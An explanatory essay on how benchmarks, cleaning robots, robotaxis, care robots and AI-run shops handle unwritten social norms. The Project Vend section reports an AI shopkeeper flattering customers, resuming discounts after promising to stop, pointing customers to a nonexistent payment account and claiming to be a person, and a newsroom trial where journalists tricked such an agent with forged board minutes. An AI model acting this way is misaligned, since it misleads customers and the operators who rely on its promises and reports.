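Some of the official answers are doubtful. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review *EgoNormia*'s answers. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, although the person was still mowing. The 92% for people therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone would choose these actions unprompted.

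*NoRA* uses clips from the same source, but the model has to propose its own actions instead of choosing from a list, and support them with reasons and facts visible in the video. Of the 12 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.2 came closest to the reference answers, with a score of 0.385 out of 1. A scene may allow many sensible actions that the reference leaves out, so the score doesn't measure the share of a model's suggestions that were good. When three people gave quick answers for 30 of the clips, their actions also matched the reference only weakly, at 0.257. Li, Ma and colleagues warn against using this result to rank people against models, but it suggests that a low score can reflect the variety of reasonable conduct as well as poor judgment.

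Models can also be distracted by what other people are doing. In a pilot for *EgoGapBench* (2026), researchers added an action visible in the video as an extra answer option to 543 of the *EgoNormia* questions. Models often chose it, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action didn't have this effect. A cleaning robot with the same weakness might do what a visitor is doing instead of what a cleaner should do.

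### The mop

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a janitor's job. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro errands in simulated homes and streets, which the models saw in first-person images. Each model planned its actions from a fixed list. It could complete every errand with or without following the relevant norm, which the instructions didn't mention. The models completed the errand in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

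In one errand, the researchers told the models that the floor was a bit dirty and asked them to take a mop and clean it. A considerate person would put the mop back afterwards. The models cleaned the floor in 63% of the 150 trials and returned the mop in none. The researchers then repeated the errands, adding either a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, or the specific rule. The table gives the share of trials in which the models followed the norm.

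| Errand | Unstated norm | No reminder | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | Put the mop back | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Eat some bread | Wash the dish | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Find a friend's ball | Stay out of other people's bedrooms | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| Rest while out with a grandparent | Put the grandparent first | 7% | 32% | 49% |
| Fetch a toy that someone is standing near | Speak to the person first | 38% | 90% | 97% |

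All three models were certainly trained on text about people putting tools away, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The set-up may be partly responsible, because a trial ended as soon as the model judged the task complete, and a model that did so once the floor was clean had no chance to put the mop away. But a real robot also has to decide when it has finished, and a janitor's job includes removing the mop from the corridor.

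Zhao and colleagues tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Adding five general norms from a database of more than 150,000 raised the share of trials in which it followed the norm only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Adding a short description of the relevant part of the scene raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that finding the evidence in the scene is harder for the model than knowing the norms. This is plausible, but the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm was being tested. For the mop, they wrote that the tool had a storage place and would be out of it after use, which strongly hinted at the norm. Nobody checked separately whether the five norms from the database were relevant.

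This conclusion seems to conflict with *EgoNormia*, where few of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, but the two tests measure different things. A model can recognise a mop and a cupboard without recognising that they matter. *EgoNormia*'s multiple-choice options draw attention to the norms involved, whereas a robot at work has no such list.

Even when given the specific rule, the models followed the norm in only 63.8% of trials, sometimes at the expense of the errand. In one task, the model was lost and had to ask for directions without interrupting people who were talking. Stating the rule raised compliance from 69% to 93%, but the share of trials in which the model also completed the errand fell from 56% to 43%.

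### Learning the customs of a place

Some norms are specific to a single ward or shop, so they can't be learned from general reading. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a new care home worker, who has to learn where to walk without disrupting residents, when the television channel can be changed and how residents line up for snacks. The test itself uses simpler simulated places, such as a café and a clothing shop. A newcomer has 200 steps to work out a hidden custom while running errands among other figures, and a red cross appears above anyone who breaks it. The researchers chose arbitrary customs, such as a ban on leaving by a certain door, so that a model couldn't already know them.

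Claude Opus 5 did best among the models, completing 55.3% of later errands without breaking the custom. People scored 88%, but this counts only the best of about four people who tried each custom. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% when it had to discover the custom and 90.7% when the researchers told it the custom, so it could evidently follow the customs but had trouble discovering them.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol saw others go near members of another group 173 times without a penalty, but it kept believing that nobody could do so until it received a penalty that didn't fit that belief. People reported learning mostly by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes. A porter like Lee can learn from experienced colleagues without upsetting a patient first, but a robot that learned as these models did would have to upset some patients.

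A model that learns customs by watching others can also pick up their meaningless habits. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model joined a group of AI agents that shared their answers to exam questions only with members who followed a hidden custom, such as using a made-up word. Stronger models helped the newcomer by editing its messages. The stronger models that followed the custom better also copied more of the group's meaningless habits, even when the researchers penalised this. Li, Zhang and colleagues got a better result when they added a meaningless habit to eight customs that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the custom, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight.

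Real workplaces are easier because most customs on a ward have a purpose that a newcomer can guess, but mistakes are harder to notice because no red cross marks them. Wynn and colleagues point out that people usually enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule somebody broke. For example, an annoyed home care client may stop talking.

### What cleaners and clients don't write

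Models learn from what people write, and cleaners and aides write relatively little about their work. They also have reason to hide some of their customs. There are exceptions, such as jomo's account of the nursing home and the forum where self-checkout staff complain. Many of the cases in the field studies are also already in print, so a model that gives a wise answer about Luke and the angry father may have read the story. A fair test would collect new situations from experienced aides, ask other aides to rate the possible responses, and see how well a model predicts their ratings.

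Those ratings might differ from the public's. Most shoppers would probably say that a clerk shouldn't look bored while handling a return, but the Black women at the Toy Warehouse had good reason to look bored. A model that predicted average opinion perfectly would still rate their behavior as inappropriate.

Average opinion is also a poor guide to one person. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that language models often misrepresent individuals, although their responses sound plausible. The model they trained specifically to predict behaviour was up to 28% more accurate about individuals than leading general models. Such training might help when an agency knows a few facts about a new client, but it wouldn't reveal that Mrs. Silverman likes her baths nearly scalding unless somebody had recorded it.

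Even a full record of someone's preferences doesn't show their state at a given moment. *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (Stefik, 2024) draws on work from Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee's laboratory at Cornell University to list questions that come up when a robot feeds a strawberry to a disabled person. Is the piece small enough for this client? Has the client signalled that they are ready, or are they still swallowing, talking or about to cough? Has something distracted them? A language model could probably write much of this list itself, but answering the questions requires watching the client's face, because the answers change from one bite to the next.

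People may also apply different norms to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated most ways of dividing a sum of money as less appropriate when a language model chose them on someone's behalf than when a person did. If this extends to other conduct, knowing very well how a good cleaner behaves may not be enough to work out how a robot should behave. For example, the father who shouted at Luke might not have been comforted by seeing a machine clean the room again.

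## Cleaning robots, robotaxis, care robots and AI-run shops in use

Robots already mop airports, drive passengers across cities and lift care home residents out of bed, and AI models have begun to run small shops. Researchers have watched many of these machines at work among people who never agreed to take part in a test. The researchers' reports describe which unwritten judgments the machines don't make and who makes them instead.

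### Gates, queues and toilet doors

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analysed six hours of video of two commercial cleaning robots at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided bumping into anyone but often got in the way.

In one scene, a robot swept the floor around a closed gate without bothering anybody. A few moments later a plane began to unload. The robot drove into the stream of passengers, got stuck behind a luggage trolley and blocked people's way until a cleaning supervisor steered it out by hand.

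In a large hall, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and a mother with her child, who all stopped too. After a few seconds they walked around it, but it started moving again, straight into the mother's new path. She had to pull her child along almost at a run to get past.

Three people were queueing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. They stepped apart to let it through. It stopped, wiggled from side to side and turned its steering wheel one way and then the other. It then went round the queue on the side where the third person had to move out of its way. Outside the toilets, a robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors and drove between a couple and their bags.

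The missing judgments resemble Mike's decision to stop mopping for a patient, and anyone could state each one in a sentence, such as "don't drive through a queue". Some would be easy to give the robot. The airport knows when each plane will arrive, so it could keep the robot away from the gate then. The queue is harder, because the robot has to recognise that three people in a line are waiting for coffee and that their order matters to them.

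The video doesn't show how common such scenes are, because Brown and colleagues picked out 40 noteworthy moments and then chose the clearest examples. They concede that the delays were short and that the robots may not be especially advanced. The cleaning staff thought the robots saved them time, but preferred to run them at night, sometimes re-cleaned areas after them, and took over when a robot got too close to people.

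### Seven missed pieces of litter

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested three robots in German public places over three years. A sweeping robot in a railway station underpass cleaned about 14 square metres a minute. A litter-collecting robot in a Munich park had to find cigarette ends and bottle caps that the testers had scattered.

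The litter robot collected all 15 items (100%) on a patch of gravel where nobody disturbed it, but only 16 of the 23 (70%) scattered on the lawn. It missed most of the other seven because they lay near people and it kept its distance, as a considerate park keeper would. A developer who trained a robot only on the share of litter collected would be rewarding it for cleaning closer to people's picnic blankets.

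Besides this score, Memmesheimer and colleagues assessed safety, cost and the quality of the robots' encounters with people. For safety, they built test objects representing a five-year-old child, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill, because a robot that knocks over a grill can scatter hot embers. The litter robot's camera failed to detect the grill leg. The early plans for the underpass also included timing how long pedestrians took to get past the robot, which would measure the kind of delay the mother in the airport experienced.

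However, passers-by never filled in the questionnaire, so only the testers, who were professional robot researchers, rated the encounters and judged whether the robot was a nuisance. The testers also found that many items on their long checklist for good interaction didn't suit a park or an underpass and had to be adapted to each place.

### Patchwork

When a robot lacks the judgment a task requires, somebody nearby usually supplies it. Fox, Shorey and colleagues (*Patchwork*, 2023) observed and interviewed people at two American sites that deal with waste. They call this work "patchwork", meaning the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is said to do and what it does.

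The most detailed account is *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022). It follows janitors at an airport in the American Rust Belt for 20 months after a robotics company lent the airport four floor-cleaning robots with ultraviolet lights. The company charged nothing because it was using the airport to test new software. The pandemic had cut the cleaning staff from 79 to about ten, and the airport had not yet hired everyone back.

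Janitors described robots that jerked back and forth when people passed on both sides and spilled water when they stopped. Someone then had to leave her round to mop up before a passenger slipped. One janitor complained that the robots added ten minutes to her routine. Another pointed to a black smudge on a folding chair and said a person would see it and deal with it at once, but he couldn't say the robot would.

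The robots' maker had designed them for quiet places, but the airport's administrators kept them running during the day, partly to reassure travellers and to show that the airport was modern. Antoni, a shift manager, had the most training on the cleaning staff, but he circled five of the 14 tasks on his maintenance checklist as ones nobody had taught him to do. He rarely met the company's technician, so to find out whether the technician had visited, he left a spare scrubber on top of a broken robot and checked later whether it had moved.

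Staff also made the robots break down less often by emptying the water tanks and taking off the scrubbers. The altered robots could still complete their routes and shine their lights on the floor, but they no longer removed any dirt. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and Essential Labor* that such robots record every move, and that a manager could use the record as proof that an area is clean. In this case that proof would be false, and a developer who trained the next robot on the same records would be counting the altered robots' runs as successes.

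At a recycling plant in the American South, Spektor and colleagues found some workers removing unsuitable rubbish before it reached the sorting machines and others pulling out what the machines had missed. The general manager explained that flattened containers "act like paper" on the line and end up sorted with the paper. He said the company called these workers sorters, but that they were really quality controllers. The plant ran about one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machinery problems.

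*Patchwork* argues that this labour hides the machine's shortcomings and so hides the worker as well, according to the summary in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026). Successful patchwork is hard to notice because a visitor to the airport sees only a robot and a dry floor. Moradi and colleagues note that the people who do this work tend to be those whose jobs the machine was meant to take over. Cashiers who watched over self-checkout machines are another example. The airport workers face an awkward choice, because helping the robot makes it look more capable than it is, but a passenger may slip if they leave it alone.

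None of these studies measured how clean the floors were or how many hours the robots saved. Kang and Fox set out to describe the janitors' perspective, and met many of the janitors in two half-hour workshops before the morning shift. The robots they studied were early versions, and the airport was short of staff. The studies are good evidence that robots create new work for cleaners, but they don't establish that the new work exceeds the old.

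### The car that stopped for a family

Robotaxis get more attention than cleaning robots, and more of their behaviour is on record. "The Halting Problem" (2023), by Brown and two colleagues, analysed 18 hours of video that enthusiasts had filmed from inside self-driving cars and posted on YouTube. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one clip, in which a family of four waited at the kerb to cross a residential street. The car slowed down, and the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they began to cross, it started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the car called out, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

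The car followed the rule against hitting pedestrians, at least until the family stepped out. The family reasonably took the wave as an offer and the car's stop as a reply, but the car treated neither that way. The airport robot that raced the mother and child had the same problem at walking pace.

Those cars are now old, but the problem persists. In early 2026 Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars in the United States still hesitated at four-way junctions, then sometimes set off at the same time as another car and stopped again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan thought a car should notice when people are making room for it and go quickly. Earlier advice to engineers to be cautious may have made this harder to learn, because a car that never takes an offered gap looks safe in tests that count only collisions.

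### School buses and a blackout

Cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In one case in Austin, Texas, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. A stopped school bus should be easier to handle than a four-way junction, because the rule is written down and needs little interpretation. American drivers generally have to stop when the red lights flash and wait until the children are clear.

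Waymo finished installing a software correction in November 2025 and issued a recall the next month. In November 2026 the federal safety regulator began investigating whether the correction had worked to prevent school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports a total of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus tickets since March 2026.

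The fault could make a car drive on after it had slowed down or stopped. Going round a stationary vehicle is usually sensible, for example when a delivery van blocks the lane, and a system that had learned this from ordinary traffic would have to treat school buses as an exception. This may explain the fault, but the regulator has not yet determined the cause.

Remote workers can make the same mistake when they help the car. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. Federal crash investigators reported that the worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past. This remote help is patchwork too, and the worker had less information than a driver at the scene would have had.

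An Austin school police official said that 98% of drivers who got one ticket for passing a bus did not get another, but that Waymo's software didn't seem to learn. The comparison is a little unfair because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. If a hundred people each pass one bus, none of them is a repeat offender. But the cars share software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in the others until somebody corrects it.

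A precaution can cause problems when every car in a fleet follows it, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Waymo later said it would help the cars proceed more decisively by giving them information about power cuts, which human drivers had not needed because they could see that the whole street was dark.

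### Passengers without a driver

Bert and the other minibus drivers in southern England carried bags, rang relatives and noticed when a regular passenger was missing. A robotaxi has no driver to do these things, but Waymo's remote staff can see and speak to passengers, which is sometimes enough. In December 2025 a woman in San Francisco gave birth in a Waymo car on her way to hospital. The remote team noticed something unusual, called her and alerted the emergency services.

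At other times remote help is slow. In a case that became public in January 2025, a passenger in Arizona with a flight to catch filmed his robotaxi circling a car park while he asked a support worker to stop it. A taxi driver would probably have stopped without being asked.

Waymo's cars also can't leave if a passenger forgets to close the door. In early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut doors. A driver would have done this without anyone recording it as a task, but without drivers Waymo had to find, dispatch and pay somebody to do it.

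The loss is larger for frail passengers. A remote worker can unlock the car and give directions, but can't hold their arm on an icy step. A city could run robotaxis for most people and keep staffed minibuses for those who need help, but it would have to know who they are, and some of Bert's passengers would have refused to call themselves frail.

### Fewer crashes

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by driverless cars with human crash rates in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The last figure is less precise because such crashes are rare.

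The researchers work for Waymo, and their result depends heavily on a sound comparison with human drivers, since people don't report every minor crash and robotaxis don't drive on every kind of road. But errors in that comparison would have to be very large to cancel out a 90% reduction. The crash counts also include collisions in which another driver hit a Waymo car, so they would reflect some of the harm from sudden stops.

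Nearly everybody shares the goal "Don't injure anyone", and a company can check whether its vehicles meet it. Meeting it also depends on staying alert, which people do badly. Truckers get sleepy towards the end of a shift without noticing, and drivers look at their phones. A self-driving vehicle does neither, so training it towards this goal loses little of what is valuable in human driving. It is harder to check whether the vehicle is considerate, for example when another driver lets it into a line of traffic, because insurance claims don't record incidents such as a family having to jump back onto the pavement.

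A collision near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026 involved both kinds of ability. A child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. She had minor injuries. By Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy.

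The regulator also asked whether the car should have been going 17 miles an hour beside double-parked cars while parents were dropping off their children. A careful local driver might have slowed to a crawl before any child appeared. Fast braking is a strength of the machine, while slowing down because the street looks like one where children run out is closer to tacit judgment. Both reduce injuries, so both can in principle improve crash figures, but the figures don't show which one a car is relying on.

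### Robots in Japanese care homes

Japan has spent heavily on care robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a trial he observed of three of them in a care home near Tokyo. The robots were Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid robot.

Aides stopped using Hug, a lifting robot meant to spare their backs, within days. Wheeling it from room to room took time they would have spent with residents, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. Pepper led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if an aide stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. Pepper also had few routines, and residents got bored.

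Paro was more popular. But one resident kept trying to pull off its fur, and another became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff had to watch residents with the robot seal and decide when to take it away. Judging Paro by how long residents held it would have meant counting the second resident's attachment as a success.

Wright concluded that the robots had not saved labour and had left less time for company and conversation. His account covers one home and three machines, two of which could barely respond to people. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 27 papers that also found robots seldom saved time, because care workers had to operate and maintain them.

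A larger and newer study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), is more favourable. The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston followed Japanese nursing homes over several years. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and found it easier to keep them. Their aides shifted towards tasks that need a human touch. The homes also physically restrained fewer residents, and bedsores were less common. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of these differences.

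The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident is getting out of bed. This may explain why the two accounts differ. A bed sensor's task is narrow enough to specify fully, and an aide still decides whether the resident wants the toilet, has had a nightmare or is simply up early. Pepper was supposed to hold people's interest during the exercise session, which the aides had been doing all along.

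### A shopkeeper that liked to please

For *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers by text, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt.

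Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to order harmful goods, but it was bad at business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes at customers' request and sold them at a loss. It told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Around April 1, it described itself as a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

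Claudius also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, even though nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Claudius seems to have treated almost every request as a reason to help, whereas a human shopkeeper learns which regulars deserve a favour and which are trying to take advantage.

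For a second trial later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic, and weeks in which the shop sold at a loss largely disappeared. The rule worked for the same reason as the list of hospital surfaces to wipe, since checking the cost before naming a price is nearly always right.

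Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. The new agent reduced discounts, but when customers asked for lenient treatment, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents spent nights exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. The chief executive was built on the same kind of model as Claudius and had much the same weakness, just as models in the tests of everyday norms tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

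Claudius still overlooked some laws. When asked to deal with shoplifting, it proposed hiring a customer as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed price on a future date, until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Both rules are in writing and a model has probably read them, but Claudius did not notice that they applied.

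*The Wall Street Journal* then tried a similar machine in its newsroom, where journalists set out to trick it, even forging board minutes. They persuaded it to give its stock away, and it ordered a games console and a live fish. It ended more than $1,000 in debt. Typical customers wouldn't go that far, but some people do invent stories to get refunds from shops.

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent, which hired people to work there. The agent manages the shop, but the clerks still have to notice a growing queue, a nervous customer or a thief. The agent may also write the rules they have to follow. If it judges them by sales figures alone, it could make the same mistakes as the head offices that scored workers on their smiles.

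These trials tested whether a model could run a business, so they show little about courtesy to strangers. The customers were mostly the company's own staff, who found the trials funny. The trials do show a difference between two kinds of failure. Better tools and a written procedure fixed the arithmetic errors fairly quickly, but the model's eagerness to please, which came from its training, lasted longer.

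### Failure loops

Kawakami and colleagues argue that machines fail in a particular way when they enter work that people look down on. Developers and managers think too highly of the AI and too little of the workers, so they build a tool that doesn't fit the job. When the tool disappoints, they blame the workers, whose skill then looks even smaller. Kawakami and colleagues call this an AI failure loop and describe six failures that feed one another:

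- *Expertise misunderstanding*: the people commissioning the tool don't know what the workers' skill consists of.
- *Managerial over worker needs*: the tool serves the organisation's targets and does little for the people using it.
- *Design exclusion*: nobody consults the workers, or their views count for less than other people's.
- *Inappropriate evaluation*: the test favours the machine. A tool for child protection workers in Pennsylvania predicted whether a child would be taken from home within two years, while the workers had to judge whether the child was in danger now. Managers then compared the two by the tool's standard.
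- *Forced use*: workers can't refuse. The child protection workers had to use the tool and were expected not to disagree with it "too often".
- *Unwarranted blame*: when a classroom tool goes unused, schools and developers call the teachers incompetent.

The home care case mostly concerns tools that nobody built. A 2022 survey found only nine studies that offered technology to support home health aides, and in seven of them aides were just one of several user groups. None tracked long-term effects on aides. Meanwhile, governments and investors paid for care robots, software that assigns aides to clients, and voice assistants for patients.

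Kawakami and colleagues trace this neglect to what people in charge believe about aides. Paul Osterman, who studied home care, heard insurers, agency executives and officials praise aides as wonderful people and then belittle their skills. A nurse told him that aides notice when a patient changes but "are not taken seriously". Researchers found the same about hospital cleaners. Aides worried that the assignment software ignored personality and compassion, which Belltower's supervisors in Chicago had considered when they chose a worker for a client.

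The argument is plausible, but the evidence can't show that low status causes these failures. Kawakami and colleagues chose social work, home care and teaching because they had worked with people in those jobs. They developed the idea of a failure loop from the same cases they use to illustrate it, and they did not look for low-status jobs in which AI had succeeded. Most social workers and teachers also need a degree, so they are poor examples of workers whom everyone calls unskilled.

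Kawakami and colleagues compare these workers with doctors, whom developers also left out. Most of the early tools for doctors failed, and hospitals spent millions of dollars on advice software that doctors ignored. Status therefore doesn't explain why the first attempts went wrong. According to Kawakami and colleagues, it explains why developers then had to find out what doctors needed, because doctors could ignore a bad tool without losing their jobs. Judges likewise disregarded software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.

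This version of the argument fits some other evidence. Customer-support agents have little status, yet the AI assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped them, and they were free to ignore its suggestions. The janitors at the Rust Belt airport could not switch off the robots or move them to the night shift, and two years into the trial the janitors were still mopping up the same kinds of spills. But two cases prove little, and these differ in many other ways, such as that the assistant works with text while the robots have to operate in crowds.

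A fairer test would introduce the same tool in workplaces that differ mainly in whether workers can refuse it, and then see where developers fix its faults. Kang and Fox mention American hotel workers whose union, Unite Here, won the right to negotiate over new technology, so a researcher could compare hotels under such contracts with others that bought the same machines. The researcher would have to check what workers could actually refuse, because the janitors at the Rust Belt airport also had a union but no say over when the robots ran.
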